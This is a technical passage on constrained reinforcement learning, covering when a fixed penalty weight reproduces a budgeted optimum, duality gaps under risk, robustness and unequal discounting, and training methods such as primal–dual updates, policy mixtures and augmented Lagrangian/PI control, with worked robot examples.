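A sweep can also miss the useful range. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and looks for the largest one up to which the agent keeps more than 75% of the reward it earns without a penalty. No weight qualifies in the navigation task CarGoal, so the researchers use 0.3, which comes closest. Smaller weights might work. Because the rule is based on lost reward rather than cost, the result does not show that any particular cost budget cannot be met.

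### Reading a jump in cost

Suppose that a sweep goes from a policy over budget to a policy under budget between two neighbouring weights. The grid may simply be too coarse, so the designer should first try weights in between and repeat each run from several starting points. If the jump remains, there are three possible explanations:

- The frontier may be straight at the budget. Many policies then tie at one weight, and the solver tends to return the ends of the straight stretch.
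- The budget may lie on an unsupported stretch, where the network's frontier dips below the line between the two policies. No weight returns the best single policy there.
- Training may have failed at one or both weights.

A coin mixture of the two policies helps to distinguish these. If their costs are C₁ > d > C₂ and their rewards are R₁ and R₂, choosing the costlier policy with probability

p = (d − C₂)/(C₁ − C₂)

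gives an expected cost of d and an expected reward of R₂ + p(R₁ − R₂). The designer can compare this reward with that of the best single policy found at the budget by other means, such as a method that adjusts the weight during training.

Tessler and colleagues trained such policies, and their published averages are enough to calculate the coin mixtures. Each mixture in the table combines the unpenalised policy with one trained at a penalty weight of 100 for the swimmer, or 0.1 for the other two robots.

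| Robot | Average torque | Reward of the single policy | Reward of a coin mixture with the same torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24.0% | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.7% | 1,547 | 1,603 |
| Hopper | 26.0% | 1,139 | 2,003 |

For the swimmer and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the single policy and the coin mixture earn nearly the same reward. A straight frontier would produce this result, and a weight would then reproduce the budgeted optimum only weakly. But the same result could arise if the frontier bulged above the line and training stopped short of the frontier.

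For Hopper, the coin mixture earns 76% more than the single policy. If the single policy is the best one at its cost, no penalty weight can produce it, because at every weight at least one of the two policies in the mixture scores higher. However, the method that found the single policy may have missed a much better one. Either way, the coin mixture is the better choice if the limit applies to average torque over many episodes, as it might when the concern is motor wear.

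When the single policy does better, its point lies above the line joining the other two, so it scores higher than both at a weight equal to the slope of that line. If both runs found true maximisers, some weight between theirs must return a policy with an intermediate cost. That policy may not be the one the designer found, since another policy could score higher still.

In the Hopper results of Spoor and colleagues, a single policy beats a mixture of two policies in some cases and loses in others. With the weights chosen for limits of 25 and 400, the policies earned an average of 1,292 at a cost of 6.3 and 1,980 at a cost of 429. Choosing between them at random, with the odds set to give a cost of 24.5, would earn 1,322, but a method that adjusts the weight found policies that earned 1,683 at that cost. The wide gap between the two fixed-weight results is therefore not evidence of an unsupported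 stretch at a budget of 25.

At higher costs, the comparison reverses. With a limit of 400, the same method earned only 1,683 at a cost of 358. Mixing the policies that cost 24.5 with those that cost 429 would earn about 1,927 at the same cost. This fits the inward bend in the Hopper plot, but the rewards at the lower weight varied so much between runs that the difference is only about one and a half standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

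A classification task from Ramirez and colleagues shows how the comparison can suggest a missing weight. The average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average close to 70%. It was 54% at a weight of 1 and at least 75% at the next weight, 2.15, where accuracy was only 74%. A method that adjusts the weight met the target with 84% accuracy.

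If the average at 2.15 was exactly 75%, a coin mixture that meets the target uses that classifier about 76% of the time. The mixture's accuracy could not exceed about 80%, even if the other classifier were perfect. The single classifier does better, which suggests that the frontier rises above the line and that a finer sweep would find a suitable weight. The researchers expect that one may exist between 1 and 2.15. The inference from accuracy is indirect because training minimises a loss, not the error rate, and the frontier may bulge outward when measured by accuracy but bend inward when measured by loss.

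## Risk limits, worst-case limits and unequal discounting

In a CMDP, a policy that tosses a coin to choose between two others has exactly their average reward and average cost, which makes the frontier concave. But many safety requirements limit something other than expected total cost, such as the chance of a bad day or the harm under the worst plausible conditions. A designer can check whether a weight can still work by comparing the mixture's risk with the average of the two policies' risks. If the mixture's risk is never higher than that average, the frontier stays concave, provided that the agent may use the mixture. If it can be higher, the frontier may not be concave, even when the agent may randomise freely.

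### Limits on the chance of a bad total

Suppose a robot is allowed to cause more than 3 near misses on at most 5% of days. It can take a canal path, which earns 6 and causes 2 near misses every day, or cross a railway yard, which earns 7 and causes 10 near misses on 20% of days and none on the rest. Both routes have an expected cost of 2 near misses a day, but only the canal path meets the limit. With a penalty weight of λ on expected cost, the canal path scores 6 − 2λ and the yard scores 7 − 2λ, so the yard scores higher at every weight.

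A weight on the event itself does better. If the designer subtracts w for each day with more than 3 near misses, the yard route scores 7 − 0.2w, and the routes tie at w = 5. The best policy under the 5% limit crosses the yard on a quarter of days and averages 6.25. It is among the maximisers at w = 5, so the weight reproduces it weakly. The frontier is concave here because the probability of an event is linear in the distribution over whole episodes. If a fair coin flip decides between two policies, the chance of a bad day is the average of their two chances.

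However, this probability is not a sum of charges for individual state-action pairs, because the same action may be harmless early in the day but break the limit later. The usual remedy is to include the cost accumulated so far in the state. The step that pushes the total over the limit then incurs the whole charge. McMahan (2025) models chance limits this way, along with limits that must hold at every moment of an episode.

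The agent must also be able to see the running total. Suppose the robot has already caused either 0 or 3 near misses by noon, with equal odds, and may not exceed 4 in a day. In the afternoon it chooses between the original fast route, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, and the slow route, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 1. If it can see the total, it can take the fast route after 0 near misses and the slow route after 3, which never breaks the limit and gives an average afternoon reward of 7. Otherwise it must always take the slow route, for a reward of 4. With any penalty above 6 for breaking the limit, the policy that uses the total is the only one that maximises expected reward minus expected penalty. A weight on expected cost cannot single out that policy, because it ranks the two routes the same way whatever happened in the morning.

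Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) prove a general result of this kind in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*. They give every episode that exceeds the limit the same total penalty, and divide each penalty by the matching power of the discount factor so that late violations count as much as early ones. For every weight, the solution is then optimal for some limit on the chance of a violation. They call this an equivalence, but like Everett's theorem, it goes only from a weight to a limit. The converse holds if the agent may randomise and there are finitely many states, actions and possible totals, because the problem with the extended state is then a finite CMDP.

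Their proof also bounds the risk at a given weight. The solution scores at least as well as the best policy that never exceeds the limit, so its chance of exceeding the limit is at most the difference between the best unrestricted reward and that policy's reward, divided by the weight. For the canal path and the yard, the bound is (7 − 6)/w. It guarantees a chance of at most 5% only when the weight is at least 20, although any weight above 5 keeps the robot out of the yard. Jiang and colleagues also show that an infinite weight gives the best policy that never exceeds the limit. In finite problems, a large enough finite weight does the same, as a weight of 6 does for the afternoon robot.

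The extended state can make the problem very large, since the number of possible totals may grow exponentially with the number of steps. McMahan notes that solving the problem exactly under chance limits is NP-hard, even if the agent may randomise. His approximation algorithm for several budgets also covers chance limits, but its solutions may exceed both the permitted total and the permitted chance by up to ε.

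### Variance and the worst share of outcomes

Some requirements become harder to meet when an agent randomises. Variance is the simplest. Suppose one route earns 4 and never causes a near miss, while another earns 10 and causes either none or 4, with equal odds. The variances of their costs are 0 and 4. If the robot takes the second route with probability q, the mean cost is 2q and the mean squared cost is 8q, so the variance is

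8q − (2q)² = 8q − 4q².

At q = 0.5 this is 3, although the average of the two variances is 2. The extra 1 comes from the difference between the routes' mean costs. Under a variance limit of 3, the best policy has q = 0.5 and earns 7. Its penalised score is

4 + 6q − λ(8q − 4q²),

which curves upwards in q for every positive λ, so the maximum is always at q = 0 or q = 1. No weight returns the best policy, and the duality gap is 1.5.

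Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) has the same problem. It is the mean of the worst share β of outcomes, for example the average number of near misses on the worst 10% of deliveries. The delivery robot's slow route always costs 1 and its fast route always costs 4, so these are also their CVaRs. If the robot takes the fast route on a tenth of deliveries, the worst 10% are all fast trips and the CVaR is 4. If it takes the fast route with a smaller probability p, the CVaR is 1 + 30p. A CVaR limit of 2 therefore allows the fast route on at most one in 30 deliveries, for a reward of 4.2. At the same limit, the straight line between the two routes gives a reward of 6, so the duality gap is 1.8. For every penalty weight, the best policy is again one of the pure routes.

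A formula for CVaR explains why mixing raises it:

CVaR(Z) = min over t of [ t + E[ max(Z − t, 0) ] / β ].

For a fixed threshold t, the bracket is an expectation, so a mixture's value is the average of the two policies' values. Each policy's own CVaR uses the threshold that minimizes its value, but a mixture's CVaR uses one threshold for both policies, so it is at least the average of their CVaRs and often higher. The same holds for variance, with the mean in place of the threshold.

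The formula also suggests fixing the threshold first, as a partial remedy. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, develop this approach for a family of risk measures that replace the scaled overshoot in the formula with other functions. For each fixed set of thresholds, the problem is an ordinary CMDP with modified rewards, and they prove that its duality gap is zero if some policy meets the limits with slack. This result does not cover the search for the best thresholds. If the slack condition also holds in a region around the best thresholds, searching that region and solving the dual problem at each point gives the true optimal value.

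For the delivery robot, the best threshold is 1. The slow route then has a charge of 1 and the fast route a charge of 1 + 3/0.1 = 31. At a weight of 0.2, both routes score 3.8, so the best policy under the CVaR limit is among the maximisers. The designer has to find the threshold as well as the weight, and the routes still tie when both are correct.

Lee and colleagues leave open whether the gap is always zero when the thresholds are part of the optimisation. The delivery robot example shows that it can be positive. When the robot repeatedly chooses a route in a single state, the gap remains 1.8 per step, even though the slow route satisfies the limit with slack.

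Their risk measure applies to single steps, weighted by the discounted share of time, rather than to episode totals. A policy that causes a near miss at one step in ten in every episode therefore has the same per-step CVaR as one that causes a near miss at every step in one episode out of ten, although an operator who fears disastrous days would want to distinguish them. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) credits Bäuerle and Ott with handling totals by adding the running total to the state, which again makes the problem an ordinary MDP once the threshold is fixed. Jiang and colleagues prove a matching result for a limit on the expected overshoot above a fixed total. They call this limit CVaR, but their threshold does not adjust to the policy, so the overshoot is linear and the difficulty with mixing does not arise.

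Lee and colleagues adjusted the weight and the threshold during training. On four simulated navigation tasks, their agents had no violations in the last ten evaluation episodes, but on one task the reward was 2.58, compared with 24.29 for an agent with no limit. The comparison doesn't show how much of that loss was unavoidable under the limit. Lee and colleagues expect to find only local optima because the joint problem is not convex.

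### When the dynamics are uncertain

A designer may not know exactly how the environment responds to each action. In a robust CMDP, the transition probabilities can lie anywhere in a given set. A policy must meet its cost limit for every choice in that set, and its reward is the lowest it would earn under any of them.

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the occupancy-measure argument fails because the worst-case dynamics depend on the policy. The worst-case dynamics for the reward can also differ from those for the safety requirement, so one policy can have two occupancy measures.

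*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with a non-zero gap. The example can be described with a robot that works in a yard, where each step earns a reward of 1, and must sometimes visit an inspection point, where each step earns one credit. From the yard, the robot can stay or try to leave for inspection. An attempt succeeds with an unknown probability u between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step at the inspection point, the robot always returns to the yard. The robot starts in the yard, and the discount factor is 0.5.

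If u were known, reward and credits would always add up to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, because the robot is in one of the two places at every step. The frontier would be a straight line. When u is unknown, the worst case for reward is u = 0.75, since the robot then leaves the yard most often, and the worst case for credits is u = 0.25. If the robot tries to leave with probability q at each step in the yard, the worst-case totals are

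reward = 16/(8 + 3q) and credits = 2q/(8 + q).

Writing x for the credits and eliminating q gives

reward = (2 − x)/(1 + x),

which lies below the straight line between its ends. Suppose the robot must collect at least 1/9 of a credit. The best choice is q = 8/17, for a reward of 1.7. The weight that minimises the dual function is 27/11, or about 2.45 per credit.

| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case credits | Reward plus 27/11 × credits |
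|---|---|---|---|
| Never tries to leave | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tries with probability 8/17 | 1.7 | 0.111 | 1.973 |
| Always tries to leave | 1.455 | 0.222 | 2 |
| Fair coin between never and always | 1.727 | 0.111 | 2 |

The dual bound is 19/11, or about 1.727, so the gap is about 0.027. No weight makes q = 8/17 optimal, because one of the two extremes always scores higher. Ma and colleagues illustrate their formulas with a requirement of 1 credit and report a gap of 21/22, but that requirement is impossible to meet because no policy can guarantee more than 2/9 of a credit. With a feasible requirement such as 1/9, the same formulas confirm their theorem.

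The gap depends on which policies are allowed. Ma and colleagues allow stationary randomised policies, which use the same q at every visit to the yard. The coin mixture in the last row of the table reaches the dual bound exactly. The robot doesn't need a separate coin, because it can choose at random on its first step and repeat that choice whenever it is in the yard.

An adversary who cannot see the coin has to choose one set of dynamics against the whole mixture, instead of a separate one against each policy in it. The mixture's worst-case reward and credits are therefore at least the averages of the separate worst cases. This makes the frontier concave, and the gap is zero if some policy exceeds the requirement. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, prove a zero gap under the same condition for a stronger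 adversary. They define a mixture's value as the average of the separate worst cases, as if the adversary saw the coin. The two definitions agree in the inspection example, because the same u is worst for every policy.

Ma and colleagues object that letting the agent choose between policies by a coin flip changes the problem from its classical form. In an ordinary CMDP, this makes no difference because some stationary policy always matches the mixture, but that match relies on known dynamics. Whether a robust CMDP has a gap therefore depends partly on whether the designer can let the agent remember the result of the flip.

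Even when a suitable weight exists, the penalty problem may be hard to solve. Reward and safety each have their own worst case, so the penalised score is not the worst-case value of a single reward r − λc. Zhang and colleagues prove that the usual method, which picks the best action in each state from estimates of future value, cannot solve this problem in general. They find an exception when the adversary can, with probability β at each step, replace the next state with any other, and one of the states is a failure state after which all rewards and safety credits are zero. The adversary then always chooses failure, which has the same effect as reducing the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − β). Reward and safety now share the same worst case, so the penalty problem is an ordinary MDP again. In their car-racing simulation, policies trained with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.925 met their requirements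 under a wider range of changes to the car than policies trained with 0.95.

Other methods avoid weights. An epigraph form adds a requirement that the reward reach a target level. For a given target, the agent minimises its largest shortfall on any requirement, and a search finds the highest target with no shortfall. In the inspection example, the highest target a stationary policy can meet is 1.7, so the search finds q = 8/17 despite the bend in the frontier. Ma and colleagues attribute a method of this kind, with a binary search over targets, to Kitamura and others.

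Their method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization, drops the binary search. It improves whichever requirement the current policy violates, raises the target when the policy meets them all, and keeps the best policy found. Reaching an error of ε takes a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ for the epigraph method, but an additional error remains that grows with the size of the uncertainty set. In a simulated running task, it achieved a higher reward within an energy limit than a robust method that adjusts a penalty weight. The training methods differ in many ways, so this result is not direct evidence of a duality gap in that task.

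### Different discount factors for reward and cost

A designer may want to discount reward but count future harm almost in full. The problem that Jiang and colleagues start from has a discounted reward and an undiscounted cost. If γ_r and γ_c are the two discount factors, the penalised score is

E[ Σ γ_rᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] − λ E[ Σ γ_cᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] = E[ Σ γ_rᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ(γ_c/γ_r)ᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

The effective weight on cost is λ(γ_c/γ_r)ᵗ, which changes at every step. The penalty problem is therefore not an ordinary discounted MDP with a fixed reward, and its best policy may depend on the time step. Feinberg and Shwartz studied weighted sums of returns with different discount factors in the 1990s, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that stationary policies are not sufficient for them in general.

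Suppose the delivery robot makes one delivery at every step for ever, with γ_r = 0.9 and γ_c = 0.99. The fast route earns 6 more than the slow one and costs 3 more, so at step t the robot should take it if

6 × 0.9ᵗ > 3λ × 0.99ᵗ.

At a weight of 1, this holds only for the first eight deliveries. The policy that switches to the slow route after eight deliveries has a discounted reward of about 74 and a discounted cost of about 123. The best stationary policy with the same discounted cost takes the fast route about 8% of the time and has a discounted reward of only about 45.

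A fixed weight can still reproduce the constrained optimum if the policy can depend on the step number. Any weight between about 0.93 and 1.03 makes the switching policy the only optimum, so the weight reproduces the constrained optimum exactly when the budget equals that policy's cost. In general, choosing between two policies by a coin flip at the start averages their total rewards and their total costs, and a randomised policy that depends on the step number can match the mixture's probabilities at every step. The frontier over such policies is therefore concave.

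However, the robot must keep counting steps from the original start. If it replans before each delivery and treats the current step as step zero, the effective weight for the next delivery is always 1, so it takes the fast route every time and its discounted cost is 400 instead of 123. Replanning cannot cause this when the discount factors are equal, because the effective weight never changes.

Adding the clock, or the current effective weight, to the state turns the penalty problem back into an ordinary MDP with a larger state. Some such addition is hard to avoid. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) proves from axioms about rational preferences that objectives with different discount factors cannot in general be merged into one reward that depends only on the current state and action. He proposes a reward that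 depends on the past, with one extra parameter for each objective. Requiring stationary policies instead can make even feasibility hard to check. Feinberg proved that, with m states and 2m − 1 limits, each with its own discount factor, it is NP-hard to decide whether any stationary policy meets all the limits.

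## Finding the budgeted policy when no fixed weight returns it

A fixed weight can fail to return the budgeted policy because other policies tie with it, or because the policy's point lies in a dip in the frontier. The designer needs only one more number to settle a tie, the probability used to choose randomly between two of the tied policies. A point in a dip requires a nonlinear penalty on cost.

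### Two policies and a coin

If the agent may randomise, the designer can bisect on λ and keep two policies: one from a weight λ₁ that was slightly too low, with a cost of c_high, and one from a weight λ₂ that was slightly too high, with a cost of c_low. A coin mixture that picks the costlier policy with probability

p = (d − c_low)/(c_high − c_low)

then has an expected cost of exactly d.

The search never has to hit λ* exactly. If R_high and R_low are the two rewards, each policy gives an upper bound on the best reward within budget:

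F(d) ≤ R_high − λ₁(c_high − d),

F(d) ≤ R_low + λ₂(d − c_low).

Taking p times the first bound plus 1 − p times the second gives

F(d) ≤ pR_high + (1 − p)R_low + (λ₂ − λ₁)(c_high − d)(d − c_low)/(c_high − c_low).

The first two terms on the right are the mixture's reward, so the last term limits how much reward the mixture can lose. If the designer starts with weights of 0 and 5 for the delivery robot, halving the interval three times narrows it to between 1.875 and 2.5, and the loss is at most 0.42. Each further halving halves this limit. The actual loss is already zero, because the fast and slow routes are the two ends of the same edge.

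The limit on the loss holds only if both policies are true maximisers. The mixture meets the budget even if training found poor policies, as long as their two costs are measured accurately. If the measurements are wrong, the mixture's cost is off by the average of the two errors, weighted by p and 1 − p.

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and the problem is small, they can solve the linear program over occupancy measures instead of searching for a weight. The solution gives the budgeted policy directly, including the action probabilities in the state where it randomises. The program grows with the number of state–action pairs, so it is too large to solve for most problems that call for a neural network.

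### Adjusting the weight during training

Most constrained learning algorithms change the weight as they go. After measuring the current policy's cost, they set

λ ← max( 0, λ + η( J_C(π) − d ) ),

where η > 0 is a step size. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the budget and falls while it stays below. In a dual method, the agent finds the best policy for each new weight. In a primal–dual method, it only improves its current policy a little before the weight changes again.

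The delivery robot example shows what can go wrong. Suppose η is 0.1, the weight starts at 1.95, and the robot always takes the best route for the current weight.

| Delivery | Weight | Route | Cost | Reward | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | fast | 4 | 10 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 2.15 | slow | 1 | 4 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 2.05 | slow | 1 | 4 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1.95 | fast | 4 | 10 | 2.15 |

The cycle repeats forever. Over every three deliveries, the average cost is 2 and the average reward is 6, which is the budgeted optimum. But a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either the fast route or the slow one, and neither policy is optimal on its own.

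Shrinking the step size η over time does not help. The weight converges to 2, but the policy still switches between the two routes each time the weight crosses 2. The weight would stop changing only if the cost were exactly 2, and neither route has that cost.

As long as the weight λ stays above zero, its total change equals η times the total excess cost. If λ also stays bounded, the total excess does too, so the average excess per delivery shrinks towards zero.

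### Which variable should move slowly

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári simulates a minimal example with one state and two actions. The agent takes the first action with probability x. Its reward is −x, and a second reward, x, must be at least 0.5. The best choice is x = 0.5, and the multiplier λ is 1. The simulation updates x and λ together, using a step size of 1/k for one and 1/√k for the other at update k. The variable with the smaller steps converges, while the other keeps oscillating.

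This happens because x falls whenever λ is below 1 and rises whenever λ is above 1, whatever the current value of x. When λ moves slowly, x reaches 0 or 1 before λ crosses 1 again. When x moves slowly, λ climbs past 1 as soon as x drops below 0.5, and x rises again.

Szepesvári notes that nearly all two-speed papers on constrained learning make λ the slow variable, and argues that this cannot work when the optimum must randomise. He proposes making the policy slow instead, but this problem does not satisfy the conditions of the theorem that motivates his proposal. He also knew of no complete analysis, and found the slow convergence worrying even in such a simple case. Ding and colleagues add that two-speed methods are sensitive to their settings and hard to tune.

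### Time averages that meet the targets

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed the same jumping in their monitoring problem, where the agent must spend a third of its time in each of two regions. They ran a dual method for 1,000 rollouts of ten steps each, with a step size of 0.5. In the last 20 rollouts, the agent's probability of staying in the first region jumped from 0 to 1 at rollout 989, just as that region's weight passed 1. The agent didn't spend exactly a third of its time there in any of these rollouts, but it averaged one third over all 1,000 rollouts.

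A primal–dual version behaved similarly, but with a delay. The weight passed 1 at around rollout 382,000, and the policy didn't switch until around rollout 390,000 because the agent had to relearn its behaviour in small steps. Meanwhile the weight kept growing, which made the temporary violations larger.

They also prove that the long-run averages of a dual method meet every constraint with probability one, and that the average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which one step can miss its target. The proof assumes that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that the measured totals are unbiased. For the delivery robot with η = 0.1, B is 2, so the bound allows a loss of 0.2, but the cycle in the table loses no reward.

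### Averaging policies and averaging parameters

A designer can turn these averages into a single policy by saving every policy from training and drawing one at random at the start of each episode. The expected reward and cost of this mixture equal the averages over the saved policies. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) shows that if each weight is allowed to exceed the largest multiplier, such a mixture comes within ε of the best reward and violates each constraint by at most ε. The number of policies required is proportional to 1/ε² and to the square of the number of constraints.

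The agent has to mix whole policies. Averaging their action probabilities instead can lose most of the reward, as the yard robot showed.

Averaging network parameters can be worse still. Suppose the robot that chooses a heading has a network with a single parameter, the heading itself. The fast route is 30 degrees to its right and the slow route is 30 degrees to its left. Averaging the two policies' parameters, with weight one third on the fast policy and two thirds on the slow one, gives a heading 10 degrees to the left, which leads to the dead end. Reward and cost are not linear in the parameters, so the averaged network need not have the reward and cost of a mixture.

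Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical to store the whole sequence of networks. But with one budget, a designer rarely needs them all, because mixing two saved policies, one on each side of the budget, can do as well as the best mixture of all the saved policies. The small linear program that Brooks and Geoffrion used to find Everett's multipliers identifies these two policies.

### Letting the policy see the weight

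The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keeps the jumps and uses them. During training, the algorithm draws states and weights at random, gives both to the network as input, and trains it to maximise the penalised reward for those weights. This produces one network with a good policy for every weight. When the agent is deployed, the weights start at zero and follow the usual rule, rising while a target is unmet and falling otherwise. The network responds to the new weights immediately, without relearning.

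The weight therefore serves as a memory of the shortfall so far, and is proportional to it unless the weight hits zero. For the delivery robot, this memory produces the repeating pattern of one fast and two slow deliveries.

With a step size of η = 0.1 and a starting weight of zero, the robot first takes the fast route about ten times in a row and has 20 more near misses than its budget allows. The total excess then stays near 20, because the weight stays near 2, which corresponds to an excess of that size. After 1,000 deliveries, the average excess is only 0.02 per delivery. A step size of 1 would cut the total excess to about 2, but the theorem would then permit a loss of 2 in average reward instead of 0.2. A designer could also reduce the excess by starting the weight near λ*, if an earlier search has found it.

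In a larger test, an agent moved around a square with four regions and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four targets. The agent had no other reward to maximise, so the test shows that the method can satisfy constraints but not how much reward it gives up.

This approach suits a single agent that runs for a long time under a limit on its average cost. It is unsuitable if a designer needs to inspect one fixed policy before deployment, or if the limit must hold from the first day.

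### Methods whose final policy converges

If the robot changes p gradually, its policy and weight follow

p ← p + 3η(2 − λ), λ ← λ + η(3p − 1).

The values of p and λ stay constant only at p = 1/3 and λ = 2. Anywhere else, they circle around that point. A low weight makes the robot take the fast route more often, and the extra cost raises the weight. The high weight then makes the robot take the slow route more often, and the lower cost reduces the weight again. If both updates use the old values, each step multiplies the distance from that point by √(1 + 9η²). At η = 0.1, the distance grows by 4.4% per step until p reaches 0 or 1.

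Ding and colleagues' 2023 paper on last-iterate convergence gives two ways to turn this outward spiral inward. Both change the policy and the weight at the same speed. One of them, the regularised method, draws the policy and the weight towards the single solution of the regularised problem.

The other is an optimistic method without regularisation. It predicts the next gradient from the last one and corrects the prediction afterwards. For the robot, this means replacing each gradient with twice its current value minus its previous value. At η = 0.1, the distance from the centre shrinks by about 5% per step after the first few steps, and the robot's policy settles at p = 1/3. The method can find a randomised optimum among tied policies because it never jumps to a maximiser.

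*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) extends the regularised method to several budgets. All three guarantees assume that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare and that the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly.

| Method | Further assumptions | Updates needed for an error of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised, one budget | none | about 1/ε⁶ |
| Optimistic, one budget | all optimal policies visit the states equally often; every state is a possible start | about log²(1/ε), times a constant that depends on the problem |
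| Regularised, several budgets | none | about 1/ε¹⁰ |

The constant in the optimistic method's rate can be enormous, though the rate looks far better than the others. With γ = 0.99 and two actions per state, the theorem allows a step size of at most about one ten-millionth, and the guaranteed progress per step is proportional to the square of the step size. Ding and colleagues used a step size of 0.1 in their experiments. An ordinary primal–dual method oscillated, and its last policy broke the constraint. The optimistic method hardly oscillated, met the constraint and reached the highest reward of the four methods compared. To avoid even a small final violation, Ding and colleagues suggest training with a slightly tighter budget.

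Convergence of the final policy matters most when the agent learns in the real world. Many guarantees bound only the total excess cost over all training episodes, so savings in one episode can cancel violations in another. By that measure, the delivery robot's cycle of one fast and two slow deliveries has no violation, although it keeps exceeding the budget on every third delivery. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the weaker guarantees to these oscillations, and notes that learning algorithms based on linear programs already had guarantees without cancellation.

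*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* proves the first such guarantee for a primal–dual method that learns an unknown environment. The total violation over K episodes, with no credit for episodes under budget, grows no faster than about K^0.93. The share of episodes with a violation above any fixed size therefore falls to zero, but the bound on the average violation falls so slowly that halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. For the linear-programming methods, the bound on total violation grows as K^0.5.

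The paper's simulations suggest that the method does better than its bound. In a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the ordinary primal–dual method kept violating the constraint however long it ran, while the regularised method's oscillations died down. The problem's reward and constraint conflict by design, because a random constraint is usually easy to satisfy.

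### A curved penalty for an optimum in a dip

Neither coins nor averages can produce the best single policy when its point lies in a dip of the frontier. If the limit applies to an average and the agent may randomise, this is no loss, because a mixture earns more. It is a loss if the designer needs one deterministic policy or one finished model. The augmented Lagrangian method can reach such a point by adding a quadratic term to the penalty. Writing g for the excess cost J_C(π) − d, and c > 0 for the strength of the new term, the score is

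J_R(π) − λg − (c/2)g², if λ + cg ≥ 0,

J_R(π) + λ²/(2c), otherwise.

The second line applies to policies far below the budget, which gain nothing by saving even more.

On the chart, policies with equal scores now lie on an upward-bending curve instead of a straight line, so the curve can touch a point at the bottom of a dip. The robot with three routes may not randomise and should take the middle route under its budget of 2. No fixed weight returns that route, but with λ = 1 and c = 2 it scores highest, at 5, compared with 4.25 for the slow route and 4 for the fast route.

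The same curvature also breaks ties. When the robot may randomise between two routes, with λ = 2 and c = 1, the slow route scores 5.5, the fast route scores 4, and the budgeted optimum at p = 1/3 scores 6 and is now the only maximiser.

The drawback is that, as with Sirri's nonlinear penalties, the problem is no longer an ordinary MDP with a modified reward. Gradient methods handle this by treating λ + cg as the current weight and measuring g again at every update.

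### The quarter circle again

Ramirez and colleagues tested this approach on their problem of minimising cos x subject to a limit on sin x, where fixed weights return only the two ends. For a limit of 0.6 and a weight of 0.75, the penalised loss has a second derivative of −1.25 at the solution. The quadratic term adds 0.64c to this, so the solution changes from a local maximum of the loss to a local minimum once c exceeds about 1.95.

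For a limit of d, the threshold is 1/(1 − d²)^(3/2), which is 1.02 when d = 0.1, 4.6 when d = 0.8 and 356 when d = 0.99. A coefficient that works for one limit may be much too small for another, and in a real problem the designer cannot calculate the threshold without knowing the solution.

Ramirez and colleagues report that the method found the solution to three digits at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. Their appendix explains that the runs did not use the augmented Lagrangian itself. They adjusted the weight with a PI controller, a standard device from engineering that responds both to the accumulated error and to the current one. In this case, the rule is

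λ ← max( 0, λ + ηg + ω(g − g_previous) ).

If the violation is already shrinking, the last term is negative and keeps the weight from overshooting, which damps the oscillations.

Ramirez and colleagues used the simpler rule without that term in a classification task with a 70% target, and it was easier to tune than a fixed weight. It came within a quarter of a percentage point of the target at 15 of 20 step sizes, from about 0.002 to 100.

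### What the proof guarantees

To justify the substitution, Ramirez and colleagues rely on Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, a paper presented at the ICLR 2026 conference. For constraints that must hold with equality, the argument is short. When the augmented method updates the model at step t, the effective weight on the constraint is mₜ = λₜ + cgₜ. The method then sets λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + ηgₜ₊₁. Subtracting one effective weight from the next gives

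mₜ₊₁ − mₜ = ηgₜ₊₁ + c(gₜ₊₁ − gₜ),

which is the PI rule with ω = c. With matching starting values, the two methods therefore train the model through exactly the same sequence of steps, whether the model uses plain gradient descent or another first-order optimiser such as Adam.

The two sequences can differ for a budget, which is an inequality. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that both methods are still stable at the same points if every binding constraint has a positive multiplier. If ω is large enough and the step sizes are small enough, these points include every strict local solution that meets standard regularity conditions, and all of them are local solutions. Near a stable point, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

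These guarantees are local, so they apply only to runs that start near a solution, and that solution may be worse than another one elsewhere. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove convergence from any starting point only for convex objectives with linear equality constraints. The quarter circle is a favourable test because it has just one local solution, but a run can still fail there. If x ever reaches π/2, it stays there however large the weight becomes, because the slope of sin x is zero at that point and weighting it does not move x.

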